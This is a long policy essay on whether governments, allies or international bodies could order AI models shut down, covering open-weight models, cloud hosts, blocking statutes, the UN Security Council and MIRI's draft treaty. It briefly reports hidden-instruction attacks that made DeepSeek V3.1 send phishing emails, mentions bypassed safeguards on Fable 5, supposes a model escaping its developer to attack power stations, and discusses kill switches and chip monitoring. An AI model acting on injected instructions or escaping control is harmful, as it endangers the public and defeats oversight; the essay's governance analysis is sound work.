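Chip controls are therefore a poor substitute for a shutdown order. They work slowly and affect everything a laboratory does, harmless or dangerous. If the US government feared a particular Chinese model, chip controls would have little effect until the model's successor was due.

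### Weights that anyone can download

All the orders described so far depend on somebody identifiable running the model. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. If China ordered DeepSeek to withdraw R1, the company could close its chatbot, erase its own files and take down its download page. A hospital in Lyon that had downloaded the model a year earlier would be unaffected, because its copy never contacts DeepSeek.

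Publishing a model's weights also makes its faults hard to correct. Christakis cites American government tests in which attackers' hidden instructions got DeepSeek's V3.1 model to send phishing emails in 48 per cent of trials, compared with none for OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek can publish a safer version, but it can't make anybody install it, and it doesn't know even roughly who has the old one.

Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It promised to publish the weights when it launched the model on 24 October 2026, and by 5 November anyone could get them from Hugging Face and run the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the few commands needed to install the software and start a server. The server accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, so a business could switch to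 its own copy without rewriting much of its software.

During those twelve days, an order to Moonshot might still have kept the weights private, but only China could easily have enforced it. The last good time to order the shutdown of an open-weight model is before its weights are published, when governments and outside researchers know least about what it can do.

### What is left to order?

A government can still order Hugging Face to remove the files. The company is American and has an office in Paris, so the US and France could both order it directly. Removal would stop casual users and make the model harder to find. But people who already have the files can upload them elsewhere, and many will have changed them. Christakis reports that a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returns more than 1,000 models derived from it. The government would have to specify which of these its order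 covered, and somebody would have to check them.

Removing the official copy could also lead more people to download unsafe modified versions. The security firm Protect AI, which Christakis cites, found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's own R1 files, but it found modified versions that could run hidden code on a user's computer.

Orders to large hosts would probably have more effect. Many people rent access to open-weight models from a cloud company that runs a copy, instead of downloading the models themselves. That company has customers, property and a reputation to protect, so it would probably stop offering the model in the country that issued the order. It would have more trouble finding copies that its customers had installed themselves. A customer who rents a bare machine can run any software on it, and the cloud company often doesn't know what is running unless it inspects the machine.

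Finally, a government can ban the use of the model. Christakis and Raj list Australia, Taiwan, Canada and the Czech Republic among the countries that have banned DeepSeek from government devices. A wider ban would probably work well on banks and hospitals, which have auditors and fear fines. It would be nearly impossible to enforce on a private person who runs the model on their own computer, because the model sends no requests for an internet provider to block.

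### Does expensive hardware help?

The strongest argument for such orders is that hardly anyone can run the largest models at home. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site ITHome, stresses that being able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro is different from being able to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or 1.4 terabytes after compression. The model uses only about 104 billion of them at each step, which saves computation, but all of them must be available in memory. A home computer with an ordinary graphics card cannot realistically run it.

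On this view, the weights may be public, but most of the machines that can run them belong to companies that governments can find. That is largely true of popular services, because serving Kimi to a million people takes many chips, a building to house them and a large electricity supply.

But one copy needs far less. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold the compressed model and run it. The Business Times quotes a market price of $7.19 an hour for each B300 in late November. Eight would cost about $58 an hour, or just under $10,000 a week. That would deter most hobbyists, but it is a modest expense for a criminal group that hopes to extort millions from a hospital. A single server is also far below the threshold in the November chip rule.

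Renting does leave the cloud company with a payment record and perhaps an identity document, and a government could require the company to check customers who rent powerful machines. This would help investigators after an attack and might discourage some attackers. An attacker could still use a stolen identity or rent in a country with looser rules, and a group with more money could buy its own server.

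The hardware barrier may not last either. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is right, and if the model compresses as well as Kimi does, it needs about 375 gigabytes and fits on two B300 chips, at a little over $14 an hour. Orders to large hosts could keep most people from using a dangerous open-weight model day to day. They might also keep it from poorly funded attackers for a year or two, but they are unlikely to keep it from well-funded ones.

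## What can other countries do to keep a model running?

A country may want to keep using a model that the developer's government has ordered shut down. America's allies were in this position in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere.

### What allies asked for, and what they got

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for Britain alone.

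An exemption for British nationals might not have helped much. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it would have had as much trouble identifying Britons as it had identifying Americans. An exemption for named organisations, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would have been easier to apply.

The European Commission objected in public. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the risks a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The Commission also held talks with the White House, according to *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026).

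Accounts differ on whether the EU lost access it already had or only an offer of access. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's technology. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an offer of Mythos, made in early June after weeks of negotiation, which the directive undid within days. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. An offer therefore seems more likely in ENISA's case.

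The G7 leaders were meeting in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner. A diplomat told Rose, Rinke and Payne that the partners could be countries or companies (*Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). French President Emmanuel Macron also raised European access with the developers' chief executives. The leaders pledged closer coordination at the end of the summit, but the scheme was still under discussion, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

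There is little sign that any of this shortened the shutdown. It ended once Anthropic had satisfied the Commerce Department, and the allies regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else.

Britain had more success in the autumn. In September the White House told American developers to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the administration had reversed this by 11 October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. But Narayan was seeking access for only one institute, whose testing also helps American developers, and other British users, such as hospitals, have less to offer the American government in return.

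### Laws that forbid obedience

Some governments make it illegal to obey certain foreign laws. The case note *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* explains that the EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya that also restricted European companies' trade with those countries. Article 5 forbids EU citizens and companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in an annex, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022). The statute could therefore apply to another letter like Lutnick's only if the annex listed the American export-control law behind it.

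Even then, the statute would do little to bind Anthropic, because it applies to EU companies and Anthropic is in San Francisco. A European subsidiary that sells subscriptions would have to disobey the American order, but it couldn't restart a model that its parent had switched off.

The cloud companies' European subsidiaries are a better target because they may operate machines that hold a copy of the model. If a subsidiary's own engineers could keep that copy running, the statute would forbid them from shutting it down on the US government's instructions.

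In the leading case, the German supplier Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was under American sanctions and couldn't do business without phone and internet service. The bank argued that Telekom was unlawfully obeying the sanctions. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court may annul such a termination, but must first consider whether annulment would be proportionate, including the economic hardship it would cause the supplier, according to Willkie (2022).

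Companies can ask the Commission for permission to comply with the foreign law. Lupicinio's *JUDGMENT OF THE COURT of JUSTICE ON CASE C-124/20* explains that the German court that referred the case thought this permission was hard to get and that the risk of losing money was not enough to obtain it. A judge in Hamburg could still make an effective order, because Telekom and its network were both in Germany.

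China has a similar law. On 2 May 2026 its commerce ministry issued the first order under that law, forbidding compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries, according to Vinge's *Sanctions update 3/2026* (2026). Such an order would have the most effect on a model that a Chinese company was already running on machines in China.

An American developer subject to both an export order and a blocking law that forbids complying with it would have to break one of them. The law firm Noerr's *EU Blocking Regulation vs. US secondary sanctions* (2021) describes companies with business in both the EU and the US as increasingly stuck in this position. If obeying the export order meant a €500 million fine in Europe, but disobeying it meant criminal charges against managers who live in California, the managers would almost certainly obey it.

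The EU could raise its fine until obeying an American shutdown order became ruinous. But a developer that saw this coming might leave Europe beforehand, and Europeans would then lose the model even if the US never ordered a shutdown. A blocking law is probably more useful for bargaining. A company can cite it when asking its own government for an exemption, and customers may be able to claim compensation.

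### Contracts and trade threats

Customers who lose a model could sue the developer for breach of contract, but the most they could realistically hope for is money. A Californian judge would be unlikely to order Anthropic to do something the US government had threatened to prosecute. Customers might not get even money, because commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier when the law prevents it from performing.

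A contract is more useful if it requires steps the developer can still lawfully take during a shutdown, such as warning customers at once, returning their data, helping them move to another model and challenging the order in court. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute wants Europe to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

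Trade law is slow and leaves governments a lot of room to restrict trade for national security reasons. A dispute at the World Trade Organization can take years, while the June controls lasted eighteen days. The EU also has an Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows countermeasures when another state uses trade to force a change in EU policy. The instrument would have been a poor fit for the June controls, because Lutnick didn't ask the EU to change anything when he imposed them by letter. It would fit much better if Washington withheld a model until the EU weakened its AI Act. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Regnier said in July that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" in the planned technology talks with the US.

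AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) discusses how American developers' needs from abroad could give other countries leverage. Anthropic is so short of computing power that it agreed in May to rent capacity from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month. If Europe housed many of the machines that developers rely on, Washington would have more to lose by cutting Europe off. The supply chain for AI chips also runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

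This leverage is more useful before an order than after one. If Germany closed a data centre in retaliation, it would have less computing power for the models it still had. A Dutch ban on exporting chipmaking machines would hurt a Dutch company immediately and American developers only later. Europe also lacks the necessary large data centres and electricity, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told the Science Media Center, according to The Decoder.

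### Who holds the keys, the updates and the staff?

A government could instead try to have a copy of the model inside its borders that keeps working after the developer's service stops. A local operator would have to be able to run it without help from the developer or an American cloud company. Renting Claude from a data centre in Frankfurt isn't enough, because the cloud companies' copies also went offline in June.

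To keep a model running, another country would need the keys to the model's weights. A developer can encrypt the stored weights so that a machine must obtain a digital key before loading them. A developer that keeps the key can refuse to supply it the next time the machine restarts. Cloud companies already offer customers their own keys, but these usually protect the customer's data from the cloud company. A bank can use such a key to stop others from reading its files, but not to start Claude.

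An operator that held the decryption keys could probably copy the weights, which are a developer's most valuable property. Special hardware can decrypt a model inside a sealed part of the chip, so that the operator can run it without reading it. This lowers the risk of theft, but somebody still has to decide which software the sealed chip will accept, and if the developer decides, the copy isn't really independent.

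Without updates, a local copy would keep answering questions, but its faults would remain. An independent copy of Fable 5 in Lyon would have stayed online in June with the weakness that had alarmed the US government, and the export order might have barred Anthropic from sending the new classifier that dealt with it. The copy would also have fallen behind, since Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1 by September.

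The staff would have to be people whom Washington couldn't easily order to stop. A state may regulate its nationals abroad, so the order could apply even to an American engineer living in Paris. The operator would also need its own specialists, trained before the shutdown, because Anthropic's engineers might not be allowed to advise them afterwards.

The US could also block the arrangement from the start, because it has a fairly strong case for controlling exports of the weights. It would in effect have to approve a copy meant to keep running despite later US orders. Once the weights were in France, however, only French police could seize the machines. The US could still threaten to deny the operator chips and other American technology, which might be enough to make a commercial operator give in.

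### Microsoft's promise to Europe

In April 2025 Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, it would contest the order "using all legal avenues available". It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also promised to put a board of only European nationals in charge of its European data centres, keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland, and give European partners the right to use that code in an emergency.

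Microsoft was already working with local operators. In France, Capgemini and Orange own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software under French control. Delos, a subsidiary of the German company SAP, is building a similar service with German staff for the German public sector. Unlike a promise to go to court, these arrangements put the staff and some of the software under local control.

The pledge would probably not have saved Fable 5, for several reasons:

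- It concerns orders to suspend cloud operations. Lutnick's letter removed two models from clouds that otherwise kept working.
- The European partners step in if a court requires Microsoft to suspend services, and Lutnick's letter came from a government department.
- Microsoft can deposit its own code in Switzerland, but Claude's weights belong to Anthropic.
- Microsoft promised to challenge an order, not to keep the service running until a judge had ruled.

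The analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2025) add that the promise depends on the US government obeying its own courts.

An AI developer could make a more suitable pledge, to contest any order that cuts off a particular country's users from a model. In June Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, though it would have had respectable arguments. It is unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, and Harvard Law Review points to an exception in the export rules for widely disseminated software.

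A lawsuit might not have served customers better, since negotiation restored access to Fable 5 in under three weeks. A duty to sue might have harmed those talks, but it would have been much more useful if the controls had lasted a year. A sensible pledge to sue might therefore take effect only after, say, thirty days.

### Having another model ready

The simplest protection against losing a model is being able to use another. In June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not now "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). AI Frontiers judged that Europe could manage without Fable 5 in the short run because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available.

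A country that relies on two American suppliers has less protection than it might seem, because both answer to the same government. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of losing its model to a government order in a given year. If the orders were independent, the chance of losing both models in the same year would be 0.25 per cent. If half of the orders against one supplier also covered the other, it would be 2.5 per cent, ten times as high. An order aimed at a capability might well cover every American model that had it.

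Access to the strongest American cyber models has also depended more on the US government since June. Anthropic and OpenAI need explicit government approval for the lists of partners that may use these models, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House says companies take part voluntarily.

European researchers disagree about whether to build a rival. The Decoder reported that Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants a joint effort like the one that created Airbus, while Röttger doubts that Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. Spending figures support Röttger's doubt. Britain's £500 million fund for domestic AI is about 0.5 per cent of the $125 billion that AI Frontiers expected Meta to invest in 2026, and Meta's models were still behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

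Open-weight models are a much cheaper backup. A downloaded copy never contacts its developer, so it is very hard to withdraw, which is what a hospital worried about foreign shutdown orders would want. A health ministry could keep Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented server for just under $10,000 a week, or store the file and rent a server only when it needed one. The ministry should test the switch in advance, because software built around Claude may behave differently with another model.

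Such a reserve would be somewhat less capable than the best American models, which matters more for finding flaws in software than for summarising patient notes. It would also go out of date if developers stopped publishing their weights. Many companies won't bother. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, cites a survey in which 43 per cent said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

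### When the order is right

All these protections would work just as well against a justified order. If a model could help attackers shut down power stations, its developer still couldn't switch off a copy in Lyon with French keys and French staff. A developer that had promised to fight every suspension would also have to fight the necessary ones.

The more countries hold an independent copy of a model, the more likely it is that at least one will keep running it despite a well-founded warning. If twelve countries each hold a copy, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of acting on such a warning within a day, the chance that all twelve do so is 0.95^12, or about 54 per cent. Requiring many governments to agree to a worldwide shutdown therefore makes failed shutdowns more likely, though allowing any one of them to order it makes mistaken shutdowns more likely.

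Christakis sees some irony in Europe's complaints. Washington restricted a powerful model because someone had reportedly bypassed its safeguards, and Europe has urged others to show this kind of caution. European authorities would have faced pressure to act on the same warning.

But that doesn't mean other countries should accept whatever the developer's government decides. In his letter, Lutnick cited national security but gave no details of the danger, and allies got no evidence or notice. Christakis also points out that nationality is a bad test of danger. As worded, the order barred a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the security specialists who signed June's open letter against the controls also asked the government to commit to an open, scientific process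 for judging AI risks.

The allies' strongest complaint is about how long the model stayed off. In an emergency, somebody has to be able to act before everyone has seen the evidence, and the developer's government is usually best placed to do it. A mistaken two-day shutdown does limited harm in most places. But a government that still hasn't shown its allies any evidence after two weeks has much less right to expect their patience.

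### Notice, evidence and a time limit

Several proposals would keep the power to stop a model but share more of the decision with other countries. Chatham House suggests emergency backchannels between governments and technical measures such as kill switches, as part of a minimum level of global governance. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that the process should include trusted partners, so that countries apply similar standards. AI Frontiers wants countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada to align how they test models and monitor incidents, which would give them their own evidence.

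An agreement among allies could combine these ideas. The developer's government could order an immediate stop, and allies with local copies would promise to follow it for, say, fourteen days. In return, that government would show its evidence to their testing bodies within two days. If it hadn't persuaded an ally by the end of that period, the ally could turn its own copy back on.

This would have been practical in June. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so its staff could probably have given a second opinion within days, but the directive cut them off. The gain in time would have been small, since fourteen days from 12 June is only five days before Fable 5 returned. Such an agreement would matter far more in an indefinite shutdown.

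It would have weaknesses. A description of a jailbreak can help attackers, so governments would hesitate to circulate it. Allies that depend on American models might be reluctant to contradict the US government. And an ally that wrongly turned its copy back on could expose people in other countries to attacks.

American policy has so far offered allies little of this. The executive order of 2 June lets the US government preview the most advanced models before any other trusted partner sees them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The Commerce Department sent Lutnick's letter without consulting even the State and Defense departments, so consulting the British government or the EU would be a large change in its practice.

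## Could any international body order a model shut down?

No international body set up to deal with AI can order a developer to shut down a model. The UN Security Council could probably require every country to make its companies shut one down, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto that. The European Commission comes closest in practice because it can fine a developer for refusing to withdraw a model from the EU's 27 countries, but its power doesn't extend beyond the EU market.

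A shared authority would at least address two complaints about the American order of June 2026, that one government decided for everybody and that its allies saw no evidence.

### What the AI bodies may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and writes one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but can't tell a government what to do about it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days a year. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, which is an awkward limit for a model like Mythos 5, because its hacking skills have both military and civilian uses.

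*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can't review the bodies' mandates until 2027 or 2028.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) has no authority over developers, though a member institute can warn its own government about a model. The network brought together offices from nine countries and the European Commission, which called themselves "technical organisations". It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

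The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each country that joins the treaty to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but leaves the decision to that country. A conference of the countries that have joined can discuss problems and make recommendations. None of them has to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security.

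The G7's Hiroshima Process, begun in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can report on how they follow it, but nobody can punish them for ignoring it.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that it should include common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Standards and oversight of this kind would not give an international body the power to shut a model down.

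### The Security Council and the veto

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council act against a "threat to the peace". Under Article 41 it can order countries to cut economic relations or communications, wholly or in part, and Article 25 requires every UN member to obey. The threat need not be military. In 2014 the Security Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so a model that helped people attack hospitals might well count as one too.

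The Security Council is the only existing institution that could reach a model's hosts everywhere with one order. It would normally address the order to countries, which would then have to compel the companies. In 2004, for example, Resolution 1540 required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from groups such as terrorists. A resolution on AI could likewise require every country to stop its cloud companies from running a named model and its websites from hosting the weights.

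A Security Council order to shut down a model needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Four of the five (the United States, China, France and the UK) are home to leading AI developers. A permanent member can veto Chapter VII measures against one of its own companies, because the UN Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain doesn't apply to them.

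Neither the United States nor China, the two main AI powers, seems eager to give the UN the power to order a model shut down. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for international safeguards. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new "global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador said all countries should be free to choose their AI technology.

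The Security Council's permanent members could still act together against a shared threat. In October 2006 the Council unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test. If a model had escaped its developer and was attacking both American and Chinese power stations, neither government would have much reason to use its veto. The Council might therefore order a shutdown in a catastrophe that frightened everyone, or if the model came from a country without powerful allies. It could not have helped a government that wanted Fable 5 withdrawn while Washington wanted it online, because the United States could have vetoed the resolution.

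### Asking an international court

The International Court of Justice can order "provisional measures" to protect a country's rights while it decides a case. A country harmed by cyberattacks might argue that the developer's government is failing to stop a company on its territory from causing serious damage abroad, and ask for the model to go offline until the court rules.

The Court can act quickly. Germany sued the United States on 2 March 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national. The next day the Court ordered the US to do all it could to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed LaGrand that evening. In 2001 the Court ruled that its provisional measures, such as this order, were legally binding.

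Only countries can be parties before the International Court of Justice, and both sides must have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s and China has none, so a country suing either would need a treaty giving the Court jurisdiction over the dispute. No such treaty exists for dangerous AI models. If the losing country refused to comply with a ruling, the winner would have to turn to the Security Council, where the loser might have a veto.

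The European Court of Human Rights accepts cases from individuals and can order interim measures. It might matter for a French or British developer, but it has no jurisdiction over the United States or China.

### Inspectors who can't close the reactor

Proposals for an international AI agency most often copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The IAEA checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council. National regulators still decide whether a reactor may run.

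The veto weakens this arrangement too. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that countries with a veto can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions, and that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with limited consequences.

Governments have nevertheless used bargaining to get dangerous reactors closed in other countries. Ukraine shut the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000 under a deal with the G7 and the European Commission, which promised financial help. Lithuania closed its Ignalina plant, which used the same basic type of reactor, as a condition of joining the EU. Both deals took years, and both countries badly wanted what they were offered. It is hard to think of anything other governments could offer the United States or China that either would want as much.

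An AI inspectorate could be useful even without the power to shut models down. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that inspectors could confirm how much computing went into a model, whether it had passed safety tests and what geographic limits its developer had declared. A regulator could then learn from the inspectors, rather than the developer, whether a promised geoblock existed.

### Why the seabed has an emergency stop

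The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, has the sort of power the IAEA lacks. Under Article 162(2)(w) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its 36-member council can issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

Under the Authority's exploration rules, its secretary-general can take temporary measures for up to 90 days while the council prepares to decide. If a mining company doesn't promptly obey an emergency order, the council can act itself or arrange for someone else to act. Before testing its mining equipment, a company must guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to obey such an order.

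Countries could grant this power fairly easily because none of them owned the deep seabed. The Convention calls it the "common heritage of mankind", and a company needs a contract with the Authority before it can explore or mine there. No government had to let foreigners close a business on its own soil. There was also no commercial deep-sea mining industry to object when countries adopted the Convention in 1982.

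Only part of this reasoning applies to AI. A dangerous model, like a plume of mining waste, can do harm far from its source. But developers work on national territory, already earn billions and don't need a licence that an international body could suspend. An AI authority would first have to control something developers need, such as advanced chips.

The guarantee would be easier to copy. A national regulator could require a developer to show, before launch, that it could switch off every copy of a model under its control, including copies on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

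Seabed mining also shows how non-members can limit an international body's power. The United States never joined the Convention, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining under American law. The Authority can't suspend those permits because it doesn't issue them.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that a superintelligence created with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), proposes fifteen articles, centred on control of chips, to stop anyone from building one.

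The proposed rules would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored building. A run on 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

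An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general appointed by the Executive Council. Either government could block many decisions by itself:

| Decision | Who makes it | What one Executive Council member could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a training run above 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing | Stop the run from starting |
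| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | Technical body | Veto the pause |
| Tighten a limit in an emergency | Director-general, for thirty days | Refuse to extend it |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Executive Council | Block the inspection |
| Penalise a violation | Executive Council | Block the penalty |

The veto therefore favours caution before training starts, but protects the United States and China once it has begun. If the United States broke the treaty, it could block both the inspection and the penalty. China would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on Article XII, which lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence. These include sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

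Other members could ask for inspections and suggest amendments, but would have no vote unless they joined the Executive Council. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and Scher and colleagues suggest members could also bar non-members from renting chips or using models through an API. A non-member that tried to build a superintelligence could face the same military action as a member. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

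MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps this structure and describes a gradual route to it. The US and China would first promise not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure communication lines between officials and tell each other about major training runs. Binding limits would come later.

### Would the treaty turn off a model already in use?

Fable 5 would probably have stayed online under MIRI's draft. Members could keep running existing models, even those trained above the new limit, though they couldn't retrain them extensively. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on running models would be more invasive. They also think detecting the training of a new model is much easier than checking that an old one isn't doing something dangerous.

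The draft would require owners to power down a group of chips if the technical body couldn't verify what the chips were doing. It also allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely. Either measure would stop everything on those chips, including any hospital software, but would not stop copies of the dangerous model running elsewhere.

Monitoring would incidentally cover some open-weight models. The 16-chip limit also applies to memory, at 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed, so running it entirely in AI chips' memory would require a monitored site. GLM-5.4 might need only 375 gigabytes and could run at an unmonitored site. As developers make smaller models more capable, the treaty would cover fewer copies.

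Some other proposals are closer to a shutdown power. The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency that approves model releases as well as large training runs. If the agency could also withdraw its approval, it would have the formal power to shut a model down, but national governments would presumably still have to enforce its decision.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The plan includes licences for chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In a simple version, a chip would work only until its licence expired, and an international body could refuse to renew the licence. If licences lasted thirty days and expired at evenly spread times, a chip would run for an average of fifteen days after the body decided to stop it. One-day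 licences would stop chips much sooner, but a fault at the licensing office could then shut down healthy services worldwide.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a more conventional arrangement, in which an international agency would develop standards, share the benefits of AI and inspect data centres, and a separate agreement would control chips. This arrangement would give governments better evidence for a shutdown but leave the decision to them.

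### The case against a world authority

The hardest objection to answer is that great powers may refuse to join, because a treaty without the United States or China would leave out most of the leading models. The division also extends beyond those two countries. In late November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and both the US and the EU had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Governments that can't agree on who should host the discussion are a long way from agreeing on who should have the power to order a shutdown.

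MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a disaster or a near miss. This is a fair point and a good reason to have a draft ready. But a frightened government might prefer to keep the strongest models for itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses critics who contrast today's disagreement about AI risk with the more united response to the bombing of Hiroshima, an event that has had no equivalent in AI.

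Creating a new agency would also take far longer than a new model takes to spread. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model for inspections only thirteen years after its founding. Once set up, the agency could act in an emergency without a full debate first, because its members could let one official issue a temporary order and vote on it later, as states do for the seabed.

The agency could verify that a public chatbot was offline by sending it a question, but it would have much more trouble verifying that the developer, or an army, had stopped using the model in private. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals rely on tools that aren't yet good enough, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proof of what a training run did. Scher and colleagues propose using human inspectors in the meantime, and cite an estimate that secure chip controls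 will take two to five more years.

A body that can shut down any country's models could also abuse that power. Members might vote to damage a rival's industry or shut down a model whose output criticised them. Members could limit this danger by requiring published reasons, an expiry date and a right of appeal. MIRI's draft has few such protections for ordinary members, since appeals go mainly to an Executive Council in which two governments hold all the votes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring of chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, but think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

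Someone can accept MIRI's account of the danger and still doubt its proposed treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds two steps in the argument of MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* much less fully defended than the rest: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now.

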